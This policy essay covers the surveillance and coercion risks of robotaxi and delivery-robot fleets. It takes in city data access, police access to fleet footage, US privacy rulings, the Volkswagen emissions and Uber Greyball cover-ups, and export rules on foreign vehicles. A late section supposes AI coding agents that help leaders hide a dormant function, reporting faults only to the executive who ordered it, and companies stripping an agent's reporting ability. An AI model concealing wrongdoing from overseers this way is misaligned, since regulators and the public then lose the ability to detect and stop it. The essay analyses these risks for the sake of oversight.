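Cars and ground robots have no equivalent of Remote ID. No law makes a robotaxi broadcast its position to people nearby, and its license plate can only be read up close. Delivery robots on sidewalks often don't have plates. Companies send regulators reports on trips and incidents, but usually long after a blockade would have ended.

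Los Angeles came closer to a live view of rental scooters, which companies such as Bird and Lime began leaving around the city in 2017. The next year the city made live data a condition of a permit, according to Judge Hurwitz's opinion in *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* (2022). Companies had to report in real time where and when each ride started and ended, and submit the route within 24 hours, using a common format called the Mobility Data Specification. When Uber's scooter business, Jump, refused to send live data in 2019, the city suspended its permit.

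Justin Sanchez, who rode scooters to work and to see friends, sued the city. The data didn't include riders' names, but Sanchez argued that the city could easily identify riders by combining it with other records. The complaint cited research in which programmers could identify half the people in a set of times and locations from only two points per person. ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* gives the example of a trip from someone's home to a therapist's office. Albert's (2021) *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case* reports that seven technologists, planners and privacy researchers also disputed that the data was anonymous.

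The complaint exaggerated when it said that the data located scooters to within 1.11 centimeters, the distance represented by the seventh decimal place of a latitude. A file can contain that many digits, but ordinary satellite positioning is usually off by several meters. This hardly weakens the privacy argument, since a few meters is accurate enough to identify a house.

The appeals court ruled against Sanchez in May 2022. Judge Hurwitz reasoned that riders knowingly give their location to the scooter company, and that under a long-standing doctrine people can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. The scooters also changed riders constantly, so the data didn't show one person's movements for weeks as phone records do. The court accepted that the city might later infer who had taken a trip, but held that drawing such an inference isn't a search.

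The same reasoning would probably allow a government to collect robotaxi data, because the court compared scooter rides to taxi rides. But the court also stressed that scooters were only one of many ways to get around. That argument would be weaker in a city where robotaxis had replaced buses.

The *Technical Tutorial* (2026) from POLIS, a network of European cities and regions, says the scooter standard now also covers robotaxis and delivery robots, and that more than 1,200 cities and public agencies use it. That total includes every use of the standard, so we can't tell from it how many cities can see a robotaxi fleet. Bergen, in Norway, adopted the standard for its scooters and is extending it to taxis and delivery robots.

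American cities have started using the standard to send instructions to robotaxi companies. Michael Schnuerle (2026), of the foundation that maintains it, reported that Los Angeles had presented a way to alert vehicles such as Waymo's to streets closed for a public event, and that Seattle had presented a way to send live restrictions from its 911 system. A city can use these messages to tell a company where its cars shouldn't go, but it doesn't necessarily learn where the cars are. Los Angeles also has less leverage over Waymo than it had over Jump, because the state issues robotaxi permits in California.

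A city worried about blockades needs much less data than Los Angeles collected. To set up an alert for cars gathering at fire stations and hospitals, it would need only a count of the company's cars within 200 meters of each, updated every minute. The count would reveal almost nothing about any passenger. Since the company would supply the count, the city would need to occasionally check it against its traffic cameras.

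## Who gets the footage from fleet cameras

The company's cars record far more about the city than the city would learn from a count of the cars near fire stations. Waymo's latest Jaguars have up to 29 cameras each, and the company decides how long to keep the recordings and, within the law, who sees them.

### What the cars record

The outside cameras film in every direction. Lidar and radar measure shapes and distances, so they can show that somebody was standing on a corner but rarely who it was. In its privacy policy, Waymo (2026) says it also records video inside the car during trips, but records sound there only when a rider is talking to support staff or has turned on the microphones. Waymo's *Cameras inside the car*, an older help page, mentions only the support calls. Outside microphones detect sirens, and Waymo says it tries to limit how much speech they pick up.

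Waymo uses the cabin cameras to check on riders. InsideEVs reported that when five friends squeezed into one car on Halloween, it pulled over and a support agent told them through the speaker to reduce the number of passengers. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* describes an age check on a passenger who looked too young.

Waymo may also be able to link the video to a rider's name. In April 2025 TechSpot reported on an unreleased page in Waymo's app about using camera data "associated with rider's identity" to train generative AI. Waymo said the page contained placeholder text and that riders would be able to opt out of such training, according to PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis' Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads*.

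Waymo's policy sets no fixed period for deleting video. The company keeps trip histories while an account is active, and it may keep other information for purposes such as investigations and product improvement. It doesn't say in the policy how many of its staff can search the footage. Waymo says it doesn't use facial recognition, according to EVwire, but it could add it through software without changing the cameras.

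### How often the cars would film one street

If each of the example city's 1,000 robotaxis drove as much as Waymo's cars do in California, the fleet would cover about 170,000 miles (274,000 kilometers) a day. If the city's 5,000 lane-kilometers of road were all two-lane streets, those streets would be 2,500 kilometers long, and robotaxis would pass any given point about 109 times a day on average.

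Real traffic is less even, so the table also assumes that the busiest fifth of the streets gets four-fifths of the driving. If the cameras can make out a person up to 50 meters ahead or behind, a car moving at 30 km/h (19 mph) keeps each point in view for 12 seconds. The last column assumes that cars pass at random times, at the same average rate throughout the 24 hours.

| Street | Passes per day | Average gap | Total time in view per day | Chance of filming part of a one-minute event |
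|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 109 | 13 minutes | 22 minutes | 9% |
| Busiest fifth | 438 | 3 minutes | 88 minutes | 31% |
| All others | 27 | 53 minutes | 5 minutes | 2% |

The fleet would miss most street crimes, even on busy roads, but it would be much better at recording things that don't move. A car parked on a quiet street would appear in the footage about 27 times a day, so a company that searched for its license plate could work out roughly when the owner was at home.

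### How police get the footage

In a training document that became public in 2022, San Francisco's police department told officers that driverless cars record their surroundings continuously and that investigators had already used the footage several times. Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Car Footage Gives Police Controversial New Tool* (2023) describes one case, the murder of an Uber driver in December 2021. Detectives saw on local surveillance video that several Waymos had driven by at about the same time as a suspect's car, and a sergeant drafted a warrant for hours of Waymo's footage.

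In 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car to find a hit-and-run driver. The clip was still labeled "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information". Police have also asked for video from Cruise's cars, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*.

Delivery robots film sidewalks. Serve Robotics, which delivers food in Los Angeles, gave the city's police footage from a robot that two people had tried to steal. Police emails about it became public in 2023. A shop would probably also give police footage of someone smashing its window, so the case is weak evidence that the robots work as police cameras. It does show that their recordings are good enough for police to use.

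American police can get a company's recordings in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to agree.

| Route | What police need | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | probable cause, and a specific description of what they want | a judge |
| Court order short of a warrant | for phone records, reasonable grounds to think they are relevant | a judge |
| Subpoena | usually only relevance | a prosecutor or grand jury, though the company can object in court |
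| Emergency disclosure | a danger that can't wait for a judge | usually the company |
| Voluntary sharing | nothing | the company |

Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said the company will challenge, limit or reject requests for footage that lack a valid legal basis, such as a warrant or court order. She repeated the policy in November, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*. The policy is stricter than the law requires for some footage, though a court order can be much easier to get than a warrant.

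The policy seems to affect police investigations. *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026), published by the Phoenix Focal, a small local outlet, reports that most hit-and-runs involving Waymos around Phoenix go unsolved and that officers repeatedly ask for video that never arrives. In many of these cases the other driver presumably hit the Waymo, so the company wasn't obviously protecting itself.

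But the promise covers only Waymo's responses to police requests. Its privacy policy also allows it to disclose personal information to protect the rights, property or safety of itself, its customers or others. Waymo itself called the police about the two teenagers in San Mateo, and a police spokesperson told NPR that possible charges depended on the video from inside the car.

### Ring's changing rules

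A company can also change its policy, as Amazon's doorbell camera business, Ring, has done several times. Ring once let police email camera owners near a crime to ask for video, but in 2021 it began requiring police to post these requests publicly instead. In 2022 Amazon told Senator Markey that Ring, citing emergencies, had given police footage without the owner's consent 11 times that year. Ring dropped the request tool in January 2024.

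In 2025 Ring brought back police requests for footage through Axon, which makes Tasers, and announced a similar arrangement with Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers. Ring and Flock called off their plan in February 2026, after a Ring commercial about finding lost dogs drew complaints about surveillance.

Owners could refuse most of these requests, and each of the many thousands of owners had to decide, whereas a robotaxi company makes a single decision covering all the cameras in its fleet.

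### What the Supreme Court's phone cases mean for robotaxis

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had used a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant, to get 12,898 records of where a robbery suspect's phone had been over 127 days. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search and generally needed a warrant. According to the text on FindLaw, the Court called its decision narrow, said emergencies could still justify a search without a warrant, and did not question conventional surveillance tools such as security cameras.

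The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to much shorter periods. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to make Google search for phones that had been within 150 meters of it, and eventually got about two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data didn't count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data with Google.

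Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected both arguments. She reasoned that even two hours of location data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people don't give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the credit union was a public place and that Chatrie had opted in. The Court did not decide whether the warrant itself was valid.

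Justice Kagan listed ride-sharing apps among the apps that track people. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that police would normally need a warrant even for location data from the Starbucks app. They would probably need one for a robotaxi rider's data too. Video of a street is more like security camera footage, and police may not need a warrant for a single clip.

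The hard case is a request for every clip of one person or license plate over a month. Those clips would show much of what the phone records in *Carpenter* showed, but neither ruling settles whether they get the same protection.

*Chatrie* also weakens the 2022 ruling on Los Angeles scooters, because the appeals court relied partly on riders having voluntarily given their location to a company. A city that demanded records of individual robotaxi trips would probably face a new lawsuit.

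In Britain, anyone filmed by a Waymo has the right to ask the company itself to hand over the recording or erase it, even if they have never ridden in one. On its request form, Waymo asks for a precise place, date and time, and offers about 30 seconds of blurred video. That may help a cyclist after a crash, but it would not help a council member who wanted to know whether the company had been watching their house for a month.

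### What the government gains

Police gain access to thousands of moving cameras that the city didn't have to buy, but the results so far are modest. In San Francisco, a thief took a Waymo to a yoga studio, stole some men's shorts and left in the same car. When police served a warrant in April 2026, months after the theft, Waymo had already deleted the cabin video, faces in the exterior video were blurred, and the rider's account didn't lead to a suspect, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). Police sometimes get warrants to tow vehicles to avoid losing the video, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*.

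Demand for the footage could grow quickly if it becomes easier to search. Google received its first warrant for data identifying phones near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

License plate readers show how a searchable archive can be misused. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of a bill to restrict the readers, officers have used the data to track women they were interested in or had dated, and have illegally shared it with immigration officials and with states looking for people seeking abortions. Piedmont Exedra's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* reports that lawmakers replaced the bill's requirement to delete data after 30 days with one to archive it after 60, and that the bill then failed. Police said old data had helped them solve cold cases and find missing people.

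Fleet cameras can also discourage people from protesting, even when nobody has requested the footage. During the 2025 protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, demonstrators vandalized Waymo cars, apparently because they thought police could use the video. NPR found no evidence that police had used it.

### What the company gains

The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a company from searching its own records. The Economist's *Self-driving cars offer huge benefits—but have a dark side* warned in 2018 that robotaxi operators would know a lot about their riders, and noted that Uber had once used its passenger data to identify one-night stands.

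Uber's staff also looked up individuals. In 2014 its New York general manager checked on a BuzzFeed reporter without permission, using God View, an internal tool that showed riders' movements. The same month, news broke that an Uber executive had suggested at a dinner spending a million dollars to look into journalists' private lives. Uber disowned the idea, and no evidence emerged that the company had acted on it. A former employee later alleged in court papers that staff had used the company's data to follow politicians, celebrities and their own former partners.

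Uber watched its main competitor too. In 2017 The Information reported that a secret Uber program called Hell had used fake rider accounts to track Lyft's drivers. A robotaxi company could get some of the same information by counting a competitor's cars in its own footage.

Other companies have had similar scandals. ByteDance, which then owned TikTok in the United States, admitted in 2022 that employees had used journalists' data to try to identify the people leaking to them. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, said that a Ring employee had watched thousands of videos of female customers.

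These cases are strong evidence that employees will look up critics, competitors and women they find attractive if nothing stops them. They are weaker evidence for coercion, because none of the companies is known to have threatened to publish what it found. Most of the cases also involved account data rather than street-camera footage, and no robotaxi company appears to have searched its footage for a critic.

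A company in the example city would probably find its trip records more useful than its video. The records could show that a council member visits a cancer clinic or spends Thursday nights at somebody else's address. Threatening to reveal this would be blackmail, and the council member could report it. But a council member who knew about the records might hesitate to vote against the company, even if nobody ever mentioned them.

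The company could also gain influence by choosing whom to help. Ring's early agreements gave police free cameras to hand out and gave Ring a say in what departments told the public about Ring. If the example city's detectives relied on quick access to robotaxi video, the police chief would have a reason to stay on good terms with the robotaxi company, because it could answer requests more slowly without breaking any law.

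### Safeguards and their gaps

Deleting video quickly protects people from the company and the police, but it can destroy evidence, as in the yoga studio case. It doesn't remove the trip records that the company keeps while an account is open.

Blurring protects people only if the company doesn't keep the original footage. Carscoops reports that Waymo's outside cameras always blur faces, but this is probably overstated. EVwire mentions blurring in the database that Waymo publishes for researchers, and Waymo says in its European privacy notice that the data it processes may include faces and license plates. An assessor should ask when the company blurs the video and whether anyone can undo it.

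Access logs can expose an employee who looks up a former partner, if somebody reads them. After the God View scandal, Uber built a system to monitor its staff's access to personal data, but according to the FTC it stopped using the system within a year. Logs also do little about a search that the company's leaders ordered, unless an outsider can inspect them.

Transparency reports work only if they are detailed enough. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user data worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80 percent of cases. The total includes requests for Waymo data, according to NPR, but there is no separate figure for them. A hundred requests for robotaxi data would be 0.03 percent of the total. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* cites an earlier Wired report that Waymo doesn't disclose how often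 it shares footage. A count of government requests would also leave out the company's own calls to the police and its employees' searches.

The most reliable safeguard is not to hold the data. In July 2025 Google moved the location histories at issue in *Chatrie* from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in that case. A robotaxi company needs to keep some video to investigate crashes and improve its software, but it could delete most of the rest within days.

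A city worried about blockades would need an exception to that rule. The cars' own recordings would be some of the best evidence of what had happened, and a company that had planned a blockade would benefit if they were deleted. A permit could require the company to send video and command logs to an independent custodian whenever one of its cars blocked a road for more than 10 minutes, with a judge deciding who could open them.

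## How soon outsiders would notice a change of use

Video and logs held by a custodian would help a court after a blockade. To prevent one, someone outside the company has to notice and understand the preparations before the cars move. Whether anyone does depends on how long the company needs to prepare and what traces it leaves.

Nobody seems to have studied how visible these preparations would be in a commercial fleet, so the entries in this table are assumptions about what each group would normally see.

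| Stage | Traces | Who could see them | Needed for re-tasking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | meetings, messages, requests for legal advice | a few executives, lawyers and assistants; intelligence services, if they already had a reason to watch | yes |
| Software work | code changes, reviews, new permissions | engineers and software suppliers; regulators, where companies must report updates | only if existing commands aren't enough |
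| Testing | machines gathering or flying in odd places | depot staff, neighbors, regulators who receive live positions | optional |
| Purchase of weapons or parts | orders, payments, deliveries | suppliers, banks, customs officers, depot staff | no |
| Training | new instructors, rented land, noise | staff and their families, neighbors, insurers after an accident | very little |
| Deployment | machines out of place | everybody | yes |

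Purchases and training are the easiest stages to notice, but re-tasking an existing fleet requires almost none of either. Purchases also involve people with no obligation to the company. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), a study by an association of fraud examiners, vendors gave 11 percent of the tips about fraud and customers gave 21 percent. Employees gave 52 percent, so a plan that only employees can see still has many potential witnesses. The cases of two companies that hid software from the authorities give some idea of how long employees stay quiet.

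### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006, while Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, its managers realized that they couldn't meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, with a car that enough people would buy. The company later admitted in a plea agreement with the Justice Department that its engineers had instead written software to recognize the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The emissions controls worked properly during the test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. About 585,000 cars sold in the United States from 2009 through 2015 had such software.

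Many people inside Volkswagen knew about the software. Engineers objected in the fall of 2006, and a supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail, apparently because some cars were staying in test mode on the road. To explain the failures, engineers had to describe the software to two more supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then made the software better at recognizing tests by having it check whether anybody was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen added this check to existing cars through an update that its staff told regulators was meant to improve the cars.

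Government laboratories didn't catch Volkswagen's emissions cheating because the software had been written to recognize their tests. A team at West Virginia University caught it without looking for it, and "serendipity played a major role", according to slides from the university (2019). In November 2012 the team heard that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted someone to measure European diesel cars on American roads. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,387, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). They couldn't find suitable cars in West Virginia, so they tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in California from February through April 2013, as *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?* recounts. The cars did well in laboratory tests on rollers. On the road, portable equipment showed one Volkswagen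 emitting 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) published them in May, and for more than a year California's air regulator asked Volkswagen for the cause and got false explanations. In March 2015 staff from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured the regulator that their larger diesel engine didn't have the problem. The regulator approved that engine for sale the next day, although it had cheating software too.

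The regulators made progress once they threatened to keep the 2016 models off the market. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told them that the cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. The company formally confessed two weeks later, and the public found out on 18 September. Meanwhile, about 40 employees had deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many of them. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists penalties of about 62,000 times what the road study cost.

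Independent measurement contributed most to the discovery, but the public announcement came 29 months after the last road test, and it took an insider to end the argument.

### Greyball

Uber hid something much smaller when it began operating in Portland without a permit in December 2014. It tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). The New York Times reported that Uber's staff identified likely officials by checking, for example, who kept opening the app near government offices and whose credit cards came from police credit unions. Uber filled these officials' apps with imaginary cars and could tell any real driver who accepted their booking to cancel. It denied officials 29 rides this way between 5 and 19 December. The tags stayed in place until Uber got its permit the following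 April, and the company also used the program in several other countries.

Portland had evidence of this on the first evening. An inspector standing outside a concert hall booked four cars in half an hour, and all four drivers canceled. The inspector described the cancellations in a sworn statement to a court. If drivers normally cancel one booking in ten, four cancellations in a row would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tries. But drivers who knew the service was illegal might have canceled for their own reasons, and the city had no cause to suspect special software.

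The explanation came 27 months later, on 3 March 2017, when The New York Times published its article. Four current and former Uber employees had described the program to the newspaper and given it documents. Uber soon promised to stop using the program against regulators but said the change would take some time to fully take effect, according to DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017). Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017) reports that Portland imposed no fine.

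The city then checked whether the trick had continued after 2015. Its inspectors order most cars through the app, where a company could recognize them, but at the airport they walk up to waiting drivers. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to known inspectors, the cars ordered by app should have done better than those at the airport. They did no better in a sample drawn from more than 3,500 inspections of all kinds of taxis. The Portland Bureau of Transportation still warned that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative". Other cities could adapt the method for robotaxis by ordering some rides from officials' accounts and others from volunteers whom the company doesn't know, then comparing waiting times.

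In Portland, insiders explained what the city had already seen, much as the Volkswagen employee did in California. In both cases, outsiders had good evidence for more than two years before they knew what it meant. A city that received an unusual count of cars near its fire stations might likewise attribute it to software faults.

### Warning before the first use

Coercion is different because a company can't use it without revealing it to someone. Volkswagen and Uber benefited only while the authorities didn't know what they were doing, so they had every reason to hide it for as long as they could. A company that parks 800 cars outside fire stations reveals itself within minutes. If it makes a threat, it has to tell the council, or at least the council member it wants to frighten. The city will therefore find out, and the important question is whether it does so before the first use.

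A company could prepare by installing a hidden function that would make its cars ignore firefighters, then leaving it inactive for years. Volkswagen's emissions cheating remains a close parallel, but even road tests like West Virginia University's would not reveal this function until someone switched it on.

If preparations are visible, people usually hope an employee will report them. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined a random sample of well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A delay of up to a year is quick for a fraud but too slow to stop a plan that takes a month. Half of the whistleblowers reported first to their own organization, which would not help if its leaders had ordered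 the blockade. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date was known, it lasted a median of three years.

Beri and Baker chose their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, which leave out people who said nothing or were ignored, so their sample probably makes whistleblowing look more reliable than it is. Between 57 and 67 percent of those who spoke up suffered retaliation, which helps explain why others stay silent.

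Fraud is detected sooner. The typical fraud in the ACFE's 2026 study lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). A third lasted less than six months (Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*). But these are mostly cases of people stealing from their employers, and the employers want to know about it.

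The Volkswagen and Uber cases also give a very rough estimate of how often insiders talk to outsiders. If the 40 people who deleted Volkswagen's documents had known about the software for five years on average, there was one disclosure to regulators in 200 person-years, or 0.5 percent per person per year. The New York Times reported that at least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball. Four of them talked, so if the 50 had known for two years on average, the rate was four in 100 person-years, or 4 percent per person per year. Even the higher rate could be too low for the most harmful plans, because people who keep quiet about cheating on emissions might well speak up about weapons.

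### A timeline for the example city

The company in the example city could prepare in three ways. It could send its cars to the fire stations with an ordinary order. It could write new software before sending them, so that the cars wouldn't move when firefighters asked. Or it could arm 50 of its 200 delivery drones. The durations and numbers of people below are guesses that assume everyone involved understands the plan from the start.

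If N people know about a plan for T years, and each speaks to outsiders at a rate of r per year, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − e^(−rNT)

where e is about 2.718. For the drones, 60 people know for half a year, which is 30 person-years. At the higher rate of 4 percent, rNT is 1.2 and the chance of a warning is 70 percent.

| | Ordinary order | New software | Arming 50 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
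| Decision | 1 day | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Software work and testing | none | 2 weeks | during the purchases |
| Purchase and fitting | none | none | 12 weeks |
| Training | none | none | 10 weeks |
| Deployment | 20 minutes | 1 week to release the update, then 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total preparation | about 1 day | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |
| People who know | 4 | 10 | 60 |
| Chance that an insider warns outsiders | under 0.1% | 0.4–3% | 14–70% |
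| First outside sign if nobody talks | cars heading for the same streets | a filing or log entry for an update, where the rules require one | orders for weapons or parts, from about week 5 |

With an ordinary order, the city would almost certainly get no warning until the cars were on their way. An automatic count of cars near fire stations might raise an alert halfway through the 20 minutes. That would be too late to stop the cars, but a fire department that had practiced for this might have time to drive some fire engines out of the station before the cars block the exit.

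A change of use that required new software would take longer, but outsiders would gain little from the extra time. They might learn that an update existed, as they would under some countries' rules on software updates, without knowing what was in it.

Outsiders would have about five months to notice the purchases or training needed to arm the drones, but they might still miss them. Ukraine spent more than 18 months preparing its truck-launched strike on Russian air bases, and Russia's intelligence services didn't stop it. A delivery company would presumably be worse at keeping secrets than a wartime security service, but its practice flights could look like deliveries to anyone watching their Remote ID signals.

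The estimate for the drones depends most on how many people understand the plan. If the company told its fitters they were installing camera mounts, and only 10 people knew the truth, the chance of a warning from inside would fall to between 2 and 18 percent, although the munitions supplier would still know what it had sold.

### When AI writes and tests the software

Companies increasingly use AI to do the work of some of these potential witnesses. Google (2026) reported in April that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, and that engineers approved the code. In a job advertisement, Google's sister company Waymo describes building AI agents that help its engineers write, test and deploy its driving software.

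*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group inside an AI company could use its AI systems to gain power undetected. The paper is about the developers of the most advanced AI and far more power than a robotaxi fleet could give anyone. But part of the argument applies to any company that replaces staff with software, because the company then needs fewer people to cooperate and fewer people are in a position to tell a regulator.

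In the example city, suppose AI cut the number of people who knew about the new software from 10 to 3. The chance of a warning during the four weeks would fall from 0.4–3 percent to 0.1–0.9 percent. This hardly matters, because the city couldn't have relied on a warning anyway. The effect is much larger for a hidden function that stays inactive for five years. The same cut would then lower the chance that somebody reveals it from 22–86 percent to 7–45 percent.

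AI could also prevent people from finding out by accident. At Volkswagen, two more supervisors learned about the software because parts were breaking and engineers had to explain why. Waymo's advertisement mentions agents that look for the root causes of problems. If such an agent traced a fault to a hidden function and reported it only to the executive who had ordered the function, nobody else would need to know.

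Replacing people with AI would affect conversion less than re-tasking, since people would still have to buy munitions, mount them and practice with them. If AI replaced 15 of the 60 people, the chance of a warning would be between 11 and 59 percent, still far higher than for re-tasking.

A good reply to this worry is that AI may create more records and better audits as it removes witnesses. A company can log every instruction it gives a coding agent, whereas an agreement between two engineers in a corridor may leave no record. An automated reviewer can also read every change to the code. A regulator with tools like these could examine far more updates than its human staff could read.

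The AI systems might report wrongdoing themselves. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) considers agents that could report on their users or on the organizations that produced them. But it also points out that the producer can monitor an agent's internal operation and modify it. A company planning a blockade could therefore remove the part that reports. Most companies would not want the feature anyway, since, as the paper observes, no organization likes human whistleblowers.

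But logs and automated reviewers, like other internal controls, restrain a company's leaders much less than they restrain a rogue engineer. Volkswagen recovered many of its deleted documents only after it began investigating itself, and a company carrying out a blockade would have no such investigation under way.

Logs and audits would therefore add most to the city's warning time if someone outside the company received them as the work happened. A permit could require the company to send an independent auditor every change to how its cars respond to emergency crews, along with the instructions that led to it. The permit could also give the remaining engineers a confidential line to the regulator, so that they could report an order without first going to the people who gave it.

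## How governments have judged foreign-controlled fleets

A city that can't count on a warning could refuse to let a company it distrusts run a fleet. The United States has taken this approach with some foreign companies. Since 2025 it has restricted foreign cars, drones and ground robots, partly because officials think a foreign government could take control of them remotely. If that reasoning is sound, it might apply to American companies too.

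### Cars with Chinese or Russian software

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a connected vehicle rule that bans certain passenger vehicle technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or can legally direct. The ban covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, for example through a mobile network or Wi-Fi, and the software that lets a car drive itself. It applies to software from model year 2027 and to connection hardware from model year 2030. A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars from model year 2027, even if it buys both systems elsewhere.

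The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) that those governments could steal the data that cars collect or manipulate the cars remotely. The bureau gives the example of an update to driving software that opens a car's door while the car is moving.

The bureau's case against China is mostly about Chinese law. Chinese security laws can compel companies to help the intelligence services, and often forbid them to disclose that they were asked. Companies must report security flaws to the authorities before fixing them, which gives the government flaws it can still exploit. The bureau adds that, by companies' own accounts, Chinese courts hold the authorities less accountable for how they use these laws than courts elsewhere might.

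One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid starting a conflict. The bureau admitted that many of the risks are "forward-looking" but replied that a government might decide the strategic benefit outweighed the losses. This reply is convincing for wartime, when China would probably have lost its American car sales anyway, but much less convincing for peacetime.

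The bureau originally considered six systems, including battery management, and narrowed the list after companies complained. In Ruter's test in Norway, the manufacturer's access to a bus's power supply ran through a mobile connection, so banning the connection might be enough to block that access. But the rule doesn't cover buses or anything else over 10,000 pounds. The bureau said it would deal with commercial vehicles separately.

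### Polestar, Volvo and Waymo's vans

On 25 June 2026 Polestar, an electric carmaker owned by the Chinese group Geely, said it would have to stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027. The Commerce Department had refused to authorize its sales (Mannes and Shepardson, *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*). A factory in South Carolina builds one of Polestar's models (Popa 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*).

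A month earlier, the department had authorized Volvo Cars, which Geely also owns. Jha (2026), in *Volvo Cars secures US nod to sell connected vehicles*, reports that the authorization followed talks about governance, technology and data security. The office of Michigan congresswoman Debbie Dingell (2026) published a letter objecting to the decision. King (2026), in *U.S. Bans Polestar From Selling Cars*, says Volvo and Polestar had been in exactly the same position.

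The department allowed Chinese-owned Volvo but refused even the American-built Polestar, so neither ownership nor factory location alone was decisive. Volvo's governance or politics may have made the difference, but the department doesn't seem to have published its reasons. The Volvo decision suggests that officials think conditions can make a Chinese-owned carmaker acceptable.

Even American carmakers can fall under the rule. Ford builds the Lincoln Nautilus in China and has asked for permission to keep importing it, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) explains that the car's software is installed in China.

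Waymo's newest robotaxi is a harder case. It starts as a van that Zeekr, another Geely brand, builds in China. Senators criticized Waymo for this at a hearing in February 2026. Waymo says that the vans arrive with no outside connection, that it installs the driving system itself in the United States, and that Zeekr can't reach the cars afterward. If so, the systems the rule covers aren't Chinese. An assessor could check this by isolating a van, as Ruter did with its buses, and looking for any signal that doesn't come from Waymo's own equipment.

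Congress may ban vehicles and connected technology linked to China and other adversaries. *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties agreed on a bill in early December 2026, with the ban to start in January 2027. It would last until 2042, according to *Congress Set To Vote On Banning Chinese Cars In The U.S.* (Kalmowitz, 2026). Whether Waymo could keep importing its vans would depend on the final text and any exemptions.

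Waymo can send every one of these cars a new destination, whoever built them, so the argument about Zeekr is partly a distraction for a city worried about coercion.

### Foreign drones and the Covered List

The Covered List is the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) list of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the radio approval that most electronic devices need before they can be imported or sold. Until late 2025 the list mostly covered equipment from particular companies, such as Huawei. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added nearly all foreign-made drones and their main components.

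| | Connected vehicle rule | Drones on the Covered List | Ground robots on the Covered List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | model years 2027 and 2030 | 22 December 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
| What triggers the ban | Chinese or Russian control of a company | production abroad | production abroad, or too many foreign parts |
| Main ways out | authorization by the Commerce Department | military list of cleared drones, enough American content, toy drones, individual approval | individual approval |
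| Machines already in use | unaffected | owners can keep them, and makers can update them until at least 2029 | the same |

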